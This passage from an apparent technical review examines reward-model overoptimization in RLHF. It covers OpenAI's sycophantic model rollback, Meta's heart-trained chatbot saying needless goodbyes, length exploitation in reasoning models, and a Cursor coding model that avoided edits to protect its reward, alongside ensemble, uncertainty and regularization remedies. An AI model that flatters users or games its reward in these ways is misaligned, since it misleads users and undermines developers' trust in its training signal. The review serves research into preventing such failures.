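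OpenAI completed the release on April 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company said sycophantic conversations can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and made behavior problems grounds for blocking a launch.

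If OpenAI's explanation is right, the flattery came mainly from an error in the user ratings that reward models trained on them would share. Neither using an ensemble trained on the same ratings nor training for fewer epochs would have removed it. But OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes" favor agreeable answers, and it has not published a test that separates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes.

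Preference data don't always have this effect. In the tests on edited answers, reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did. Those people were judging answers to someone else's question, and flattery may appeal more to the person who receives it.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the labels. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on 1 million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on a mix of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the policy, each on about 1 million prompts from real users.

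| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The estimates for hearts are fairly uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1 to 19% for the lower weight and 19 to 37% for the higher one.

The policy with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

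In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The reward model had learned a real pattern, but a goodbye is more often a sign that a conversation went well than the reason it did. This is a shared error because the pattern is in the labels.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the 28% increase in hearts. If a reply with "bye" still gets twice as many hearts as other replies, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The researchers found that the replies had also become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

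In an earlier test across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of these versions had been optimized directly for hearts, so the test could not show how a policy would behave after such optimization. The reward model still correctly predicted that the new policies would get more hearts, but hearts are an incomplete measure of a good conversation.

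Average response length changed by no more than 2%. Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model's scores correlated little with length. To limit the goodbyes, they suggest optimizing for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In the meantime, they found that lowering the weight on hearts worked reasonably well. At a weight of 0.1, "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline, but they saw no repeated goodbyes.

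### Length and lost skill in reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of its reward model in unusual detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 66,000 preference pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness. Its language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar overall. They trained the reward model for one epoch, or about 260 updates.

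Even so, the reward kept rising during policy training while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting the reward model. For the final version of DeepSeek-R1, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

The reward model may have learned the systematic preferences of the one language model that supplied all its labels. Repeated epochs can't have caused this problem, and a simple preference for length is a less likely cause than usual. But the drop on Codeforces is only indirect evidence of exploitation, because training on general questions could also make a policy worse at programming while its answers to those questions really improve. Human ratings of the general answers from the same run would help distinguish the two explanations.

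*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on another Chinese reasoning model, describes a clearer problem with length. The developers' generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing out a verdict, preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The developers tried training on answers of more varied lengths, adding examples designed to expose weaknesses, and changing the network's architecture, but these measures often failed to prevent the problem once policy training began.

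The developers then started monitoring answer length during training and immediately recalibrated the reward model if answers grew longer without better results. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how well this worked. Still, their experience fits the laboratory finding that a reward model can do well on a fixed set of answers and fail on those a policy learns to write.

Longer output isn't always a sign of exploitation, however. Responses grew rapidly while Nvidia was training one of its models with a generative reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that this was not reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the model's reasoning and the reward model judged only the final answer. The developers added a small bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, which cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

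Final answers also grew longer in a later Nvidia model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes limiting this growth partly with stronger length penalties. Repeatedly tightening and loosening the controls improved accuracy while keeping responses fairly short. The developers don't say whether the reward model preferred long answers, so the growth may have had another cause.

A policy can also exploit a reward that involves no preference pairs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model that the software company Cursor trains on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to users' code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward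 formula. Exploitation in a product is therefore not evidence that a reward model has memorized its data.

### Which habits get noticed

OpenAI found the goblins partly because the word is rare and funny. A similar increase in a common phrase such as "in practice" would be much harder to notice. Some of the preferences *RewardExplainer* found, such as adding neighboring topics or repeating the user's context, could pass for ordinary style. Length may appear so often in technical reports partly because it is easy to count. Companies also choose which problems to publish, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such habits are.

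They also do not show how often overfitting is responsible. Cohere's account of memorization in Command A concerns the reward model's performance and does not link memorization to a habit in the finished product. None of these companies reports having retrained its reward model to check whether the same habit came back.

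## Experiments with ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Retraining a reward model can show whether an error recurs. More often, researchers have trained several reward models as a remedy for such errors and optimized the policy against the ensemble's score.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose each of k reward models makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

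s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Shared errors contribute ρs² of each model's variance, and chance errors contribute the rest. Averaging divides only the chance part by k.

| Correlation between models | 1 model | 5 models | 20 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s² | 0.20 s² | 0.05 s² | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 s² | 0.60 s² | 0.53 s² | 0.50 s² |
| 0.8 | 1.00 s² | 0.84 s² | 0.81 s² | 0.80 s² |

At a correlation of 0.8, five models remove 16% of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than 20%.

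*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that in best-of-n sampling, the expected error in the winning answer's favor is at most √(2v · log n), where v is the error variance of the ensemble's average score. This holds if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If each model's error has standard deviation s, the limit with 1,000 samples is 3.7s for a single reward model, 1.7s for five independent models, and 3.4s for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. An error that adds the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt does no harm here, because it can't change which answer wins.

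### Three ways to combine scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes answers the models disagree on. In this invented example, five models score three answers, and the variance penalty has a weight of 0.5.

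| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer that one model badly overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

Between the first two answers, the mean scores the wrong one higher, while both cautious rules score the good one higher. When the padded answer is added, it scores highest under all three rules.

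The cautious rules compare scores across models, but the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores for a prompt. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 10, the minimum is the first model's score for both answers. A common fix is to add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

### Gains with noisy labels

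Thomas Coste and three colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-reward design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. This model labeled two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In a second version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

Most of their ensembles had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained for five epochs. All five trained on the same pairs with the same labels, including the wrong ones. They differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data.

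In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance led to no over-optimization, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. These percentages make the difference sound larger than it was on a typical prompt, since with noisy labels the ensemble's answer had the higher gold reward about 58% of the time.

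With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of quality, even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

The variance of the five scores helps explain why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only about 20% during training with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward answers on which the models disagreed.

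Ensembles surprisingly helped more with noisy labels, even though all five models trained on the same wrong labels. In the three-armed bandit, retraining on the same misleading comparison always gives the same error. But with noisy labels, the models in this experiment disagreed far more from the start, so much of the resulting error must have varied between training runs. One likely reason is that random mistakes follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing individual pairs. How each memorized pair shifts the scores of other answers may depend on the starting weights and the order of the data.

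Single models trained on the same clean labels also differed in whether they led to over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. Validation loss did not predict which ones would, and the model with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimization.

Coste and colleagues trained every reward model for five epochs, so their experiment doesn't show how much of this benefit a developer could get by training less. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a single model trained for one epoch might have made fewer errors of this kind.

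Their sample answers also suggest that disagreement between reward models can't catch some errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty wrote more varied answers, but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is under 20. Reward models this small probably can't check the distance, so a wrong one is unlikely to make their scores diverge.

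### Changing the pretrained network

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles work better when their members start from different pretrained networks. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

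The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about answers selected by optimization. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% of the time if they did not.

The researchers also had one model pick the best of 64 summaries and checked how the other models scored its choice. The following shares, calculated from the average scores, show how much of the gain in the selecting model's score remained when other models did the scoring.

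| Model size | Judged by models with the same pretrained network | Judged by models with a different pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much of a policy's apparent gain is specific to one reward model. About a fifth to a quarter of the gain disappeared when the judge had a different pretrained network, and less than half of that loss came from fine-tuning alone. The remaining gain includes both real improvement and errors shared by all 25 models, which this comparison can't separate.

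The result also complicates the distinction between chance errors and shared errors. An error that comes from one pretrained network recurs in every fine-tuning run of that network, so an ensemble of those runs can't separate it from the true score. But the error may disappear when the developer pretrains again with a new seed, even on the same kind of text.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds therefore did better than ensembles of five with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-64 sampling of summaries with the 3-billion-parameter models, the selected summary beat the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. These win rates are based on the scores of a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

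Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The table shows the larger model's average score for summaries from the trained policies, where each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Reward model size | KL coefficient | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
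| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Weakening the KL penalty made the summaries worse with the smallest reward models, even under the more diverse ensemble, but improved them with the larger ones. At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble did equally well with the mean, but the one with different pretraining seeds did better with the median (2.43 against 2.21).

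Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the answers using PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data. This comparison revealed more over-optimization than the larger reward model did. Judges trained on the same labels as the reward models can evidently miss some of the policy's exploits.

### Exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies learned even when they trained against the more diverse ensemble:

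- For helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied passages from the post that were twice as long as before.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

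The habits probably have different origins. In the Reddit data, the summaries people chose were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and the policies exaggerated both preferences. The reward for factual consistency came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A short, vague summary is a simple way to get a high score from such a model, which may be why ensembles helped little on that task.

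The increase in lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common among chosen and rejected answers. The networks may have learned to associate them with some other quality that people liked. Optimizing against three of the five individual reward models raised the share of lists to about 50%, as did optimizing against the ensemble's mean. This experiment doesn't show whether a more cautious way of combining the models' scores would have prevented the increase.

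Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Small differences between networks produce visible disagreement near the boundary between chosen and rejected answers. But all the networks may extend the same trend to answers far from that boundary, so their scores agree even though none of them was trained on similar answers.

### Which rule works best

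The two studies differ on how best to combine scores. Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules were clearly better than the mean when the labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues, who subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, found little difference between the rules, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

Differences in the size of the chance errors could explain this. The first group used small networks, wrong labels and five epochs, all of which make retrained models differ. The second group used larger networks and kept each model's best checkpoint on validation data. The cautious rules did slightly better for summaries with the smaller networks, which fits this explanation. If the models share most of the remaining errors, a penalty on disagreement catches few of them and can discard good answers.

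### Averaging weights instead of scores

Scoring an answer with an ensemble of five large reward models takes about five times as much computation as with one. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to produce a single network. Scoring then takes no more computation than with one model, but there are no longer separate scores whose disagreement can be measured. Averaging weights also works only for networks that remain similar enough, which in practice means fine-tuning them from the same pretrained network. WARM therefore can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, the variation that helped most in the experiments above.

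*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared WARM with other methods on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. The paper's own method copies parts of one network into eight "experts", trains them together on preference pairs and then merges them. In most configurations, it led to higher gold rewards during PPO than WARM or any of the three ensemble rules, but the gold reward still declined after its peak. The eight experts start identical and train on the same preference data, so they may well share errors too.

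### How many independent judges an ensemble contains

By the variance formula, averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the error variance to 0.84 s², as much as averaging 1/0.84, or about 1.2, independent models would.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models from three families of pretrained networks were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, because their errors were correlated. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model. Whenever that model misjudges an answer, all four appear to make the same mistake in the opposite direction.

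The ensemble reduced inflated scores more than it improved the choice of answers. With 32 samples from a small language model, the selected answer's score exceeded its measured quality by 1.19 with one reward model and 0.80 with four. The selected answer's quality fell short of the best available answer's by 1.80 with one model and 1.62 with four. The one-model and four-model ensembles contained different models, which may explain part of these differences.

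A second test used grade-school math problems, where solutions can be checked by their final answers. Averaging over all possible ensembles of each size kept the choice of models from affecting the comparison. An ensemble of five reward models selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

No other method of combining the scores, including the minimum, a variance penalty and weights based on the correlations between models, reliably beat the plain mean. The mean picked a correct solution for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 samples. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a single try, so the test mostly measures how well reward models find a rare correct answer, and small differences between the methods could have gone unnoticed.

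### How well disagreement predicts error

The cautious rules work only if reward models disagree most where they are most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, before the experiments on policies. They fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained network, gave each member a new, randomly initialized scoring head and trained it on its own random half of the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

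They trained a separate reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the correct probabilities. They then drew new labels from those predictions, trained ensembles on a subset and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached only 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. As with a gold reward, this comparison misses any errors that the separate model shares with the ensembles, so disagreement would probably predict the total error even less well.

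The average predictions were still well calibrated. When the models predicted a preference with 80% probability, they were correct about 80% of the time. But calibration doesn't show why a model is uncertain. It may predict 50% because people are split, or because it hasn't learned what they prefer. More labels would help only in the second case, which disagreement between models should identify.

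Gleave and Irving tested this by using the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection methods, one of which chose comparisons with predictions close to 50%, also did no better than random choice.

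The researchers suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained network, and they suggested training several pretrained networks instead. Later results by Eisenstein and colleagues support this explanation. However, the earlier test covered only summaries, and random selection may be hard to beat when most comparisons are about equally informative.

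Choosing data by uncertainty has since worked better in a different setting. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) starts with answers to each prompt from 30 language models. An ensemble of small scoring heads on one frozen network estimates each answer's score and uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers, and a large language model labels the pair. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, the best datasets matched or beat ones built by fixed selection rules.

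The two most successful rules select pairs in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other. They beat a rule that selects the most uncertain pair, so the gain seems to depend on finding large differences in quality as well as on measuring uncertainty. The rules could also select from many answers by very different models, while Gleave and Irving had only existing pairs of summaries. Because a language model supplied the labels, the method can help learn that model's preferences from fewer labels but can't correct them.

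### Deriving the rules from a distribution of rewards

Developers often choose among the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as a range of possible values with probabilities attached. An imaginary adversary may shift probability toward low values, but pays a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original distribution. The lowest value the adversary can reach, including that cost, is

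effective reward = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) ).

A large β weakens the adversary, so the formula approaches the mean, while it approaches the minimum as β goes to zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the variance 1.44 and the minimum −1.

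| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty with weight 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

The two agree when β is large. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives −5.8, far below the score from any of the ten models. The penalty is inaccurate here because the scores fall into two separate groups, which is very different from a normal distribution.

Hahami and colleagues propose using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune the weight separately. This default gives a much larger weight than the ones that worked in the earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would give 50. Hahami and colleagues do allow the two values of β to differ, and their derivation doesn't require them to be equal. Their paper is theoretical, so it provides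 no evidence about which weight trains better policies.

They also point out that a small ensemble estimates the variance poorly. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%. An answer can therefore avoid the penalty when the five models agree by chance, and a policy that searches widely will find such answers.

An optimistic version of the formula adds σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution instead of subtracting it. It comes from averaging over the possible rewards without an adversary. Whether uncertainty should lower a score therefore depends on how much one chooses to guard against exploitation, not just on the probabilities.

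### Uncertainty from a single model

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. One method places a probability distribution over the weights of the scoring head and leaves the rest of the network fixed. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a version with these steps:

1. Run each answer through a frozen language model and keep the resulting list of internal numbers, z.
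2. Fit the weights θ of a linear scoring head with the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength is λ.
3. For each training pair, subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's to get a difference d. Add up the products ddᵀ over all pairs, then add λ times the identity matrix. Call the result H.
4. Score a new answer as r = θᵀz and compute its uncertainty as u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
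5. Use r − βu and r + βu as the lower and upper bounds, where β sets how wide the interval is.

H measures how much information the training comparisons provide about each direction in feature space. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and λ = 1. In 100 pairs, the answers differ by one unit in accuracy and have the same length. An answer with one unit of accuracy and no length then has an uncertainty of 0.10. An answer with three units of length and no accuracy has an uncertainty of 3, because the pairs provide no information about length. Optimizing a policy against the lower bound would follow the same principle as pessimistic maximum likelihood.

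If we now add 100 pairs that differ by one unit in length, with the longer answer usually preferred, the uncertainty for three units of length drops from 3 to 0.30. If the model has learned a bonus of 0.5 per unit of length and β = 1, the lower bound still rises by 0.4 for each extra unit. Both the bonus and the uncertainty grow in proportion to length, so the penalty stays smaller than the bonus at any length.

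The method would give the same uncertainty if the shorter answers had won, because H doesn't depend on which answer people chose. The full calculation gives more weight to pairs with small margins, but the researchers dropped these weights to save computation when new labels arrive. In either version, u measures how well the data cover an answer's features, so it can't detect systematic errors in the labels.

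*RewardUQ* compares this method with three others: an ensemble of small scoring networks, an ensemble of LoRA add-ons, and repeated predictions from one DPO-trained model with random parts of its final layer switched off. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. They counted a ranking as confident if the two answers' score intervals did not overlap. For example, scores of 2 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 0.3 give a confident ranking, but 2 ± 0.8 and 1 ± 0.3 do not.

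The main measure rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident wrong ones. For a model with 80% accuracy, one confident mistake lowers the score as much as 2.3 confident correct rankings raise it. The Bayesian scoring head scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on UltraFeedback.

The starting network mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the network frozen did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 language model instead, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the network. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In the two cases they examined most closely, all the methods were similarly well calibrated, with predicted probabilities off by less than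 10 percentage points on average.

The researchers trained no policies, so they didn't test whether the intervals remain reasonable for answers that a policy finds by optimization. The models are also built on one specialized starting network, so they share any errors it learned from its 26 million pairs.

### Why agreement can't rule out a shared error

Better estimates of disagreement can't solve this problem. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives one answer a score of 3 and another a score of 2. The first answer may be better by one point, or the two may be equally good and every model may overrate the first by one point because it is longer. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is the same too. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that, without further assumptions, the scores alone can't determine how large the shared error is.

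Disagreement between the models therefore detects chance errors from random starting weights and the order of the data. If the ensemble includes several pretrained networks, it also detects some errors from pretraining. As a policy learns to avoid answers on which the models disagree, the errors it can still exploit are increasingly those the models share.

Detecting errors that the whole ensemble shares takes a separate judge of quality, such as new human ratings or a program that checks the answer. If the judge is another reward model, its own errors can be mistaken for shared errors in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can correct for this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. When they compared two reward models as outside judges, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.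 The two judges tended to disagree about which open-ended answers were better, so they offer little help in measuring the ensemble's shared errors on those prompts.

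## Experiments with regularization, softer labels and bias removal

An ensemble needs several reward models and still misses the errors they share. Other remedies work on a single reward model. Some limit overfitting during training, and others are meant to stop the model from rewarding a particular feature, such as length.

### Softer labels and required margins

Ordinary training treats the chosen answer as certain to win, which is why margins keep growing. Label smoothing assumes instead that it wins with probability 1 − ε. For a margin m, the loss becomes

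loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m).

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Command A's fixed label of 0.999 works the same way but puts the lowest loss at a higher margin. Iterative Data Smoothing instead moves each label toward the model's own prediction. Label smoothing sets the same target margin for every pair, but the true margin depends on what share of people prefer the chosen answer. It is 4.6 if 99% do and 0.4 if 60% do.

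A margin loss addresses a different problem. It subtracts a required lead k from the margin:

loss = −log σ(m − k).

Developers set k higher when the two answers' ratings in the dataset differ more. Setting k = 1 raises the loss on a pair with a margin of 1 from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes harder to widen the margin. Varying k gives the reward model information about how much better one answer is, which might counteract reward collapse, but it sets no upper limit on the margin.

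### Preserving the pretrained features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared both methods with one of their own. Because a new scoring head starts with random weights, training through it can distort the features that the network learned in pretraining. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output layer next to the scoring head and trains the network on two tasks at once:

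loss = (1 − α) · (usual loss) + α · (text-generation loss).

The text-generation loss falls when the network gives the chosen answer a higher probability. By default, α is only 0.01. The method needs no extra data or second reward model.

Yang and colleagues derive this loss by adding a worst-case term to the usual loss, the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could get from the reward model. The policy that gets this reward has the closed form given in the theory section, so they can rewrite the term using that policy's probabilities. If the chosen answers' scores average zero, minimizing the term means raising the probability that this policy gives to the chosen answers. In practice the method replaces this policy with a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

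They trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They measured the models' accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside datasets: HHH, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Method | Same source, 40,000 pairs | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Same source, 400,000 pairs | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
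|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, trained head | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Margin loss | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

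GRM trained on 40,000 pairs scored higher on HHH than an ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. Its advantage was much smaller on pairs from the same source as the training data, so testing only on those would have missed most of the benefit.

The results depended on which text-generation loss GRM used. The table shows the version that imitates chosen answers. With 40,000 pairs, a version based on the DPO loss scored 71.6 on HHH, slightly below the ensemble, and a simplified DPO version scored 76.6. With 400,000 pairs, all three versions scored about the same.

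A smaller experiment supports the idea that training distorts pretrained features. With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training scored 65.1 on HHH, a model whose network stayed frozen scored 68.8, and GRM scored 71.9. With 40,000 pairs, ordinary training overtook the frozen network, so changing the network's features did harm mainly when there were few pairs.

Label smoothing and the margin loss each helped one reward model and hurt another. For models trained on 40,000 pairs, label smoothing raised the Mistral 7B model's average score on RewardBench from 68.2 to 72.1 but lowered the Gemma model's from 64.5 to 61.1. The margin loss lowered the Mistral model's score to 62.8 and raised the Gemma model's to 66.1. The label smoothing formula in the paper's appendix has the same sign inside both logarithms, which would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiments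 used that formula, they did not test label smoothing.

GRM's lead does not come mainly from its default scoring head, which is larger than the one in most of the other reward models. A version with an ordinary linear head still scored 69.5 with Gemma and 78.3 with Mistral on RewardBench.

Most of the gain with Mistral came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. These questions include the math pairs in which every correct answer boxes its result, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for that format. Label smoothing reached 79.7% on the same questions and the margin loss only 43.6%, a surprisingly wide range for such small changes to the loss.

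### Regularized reward models and policies

Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with the gold-reward design. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled 20,000 pairs, and reward models trained on those labels selected the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When the trained reward models also had 7 billion parameters, choosing answers with GRM raised the gold reward by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. The margin loss and the ensembles helped, but less than GRM.

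The differences were larger with PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. The gold reward fell early in training under the other reward models but kept rising under GRM. Flipping 25% of the labels at random made over-optimization worse for most methods. Under GRM, the gold reward still rose by more than 1.0 at its peak and did not fall much afterward.

The noise test suggests that the method reduces chance errors, but it can't detect errors that the reward models share with the gold model. The gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection and started from the same Mistral network as the larger reward models. All the reward models in the main comparisons were trained for two epochs, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit a developer could get by stopping after one.

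Later tests of released GRM models found strong spurious preferences. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu et al., 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter GRM on RM-Bench. The model ranked the correct answer first 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate formatting, but only 39.1% of the time when the wrong answer did. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) paired good legal and policy answers with versions that left out necessary caveats. A 3-billion-parameter GRM preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs.

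Neither paper compares these models with versions trained without the regularization, so the method may have reduced the errors somewhat. But nothing in its loss discourages the model from relying on features that reliably correlate with preference in the data. If chosen answers tend to have elaborate formatting, the text-generation loss trains the network to produce that formatting too.

### Compressing what the reward model uses

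Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant information before the scoring head can use it. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each answer into a compressed representation z and computes the score from z alone. Training balances two quantities:

(information in z about the preference label) − c · (information in z about the text).

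The first term keeps whatever helps predict which answer people chose. The second discards everything else, and c sets how strongly it does so. This method is called an information bottleneck.

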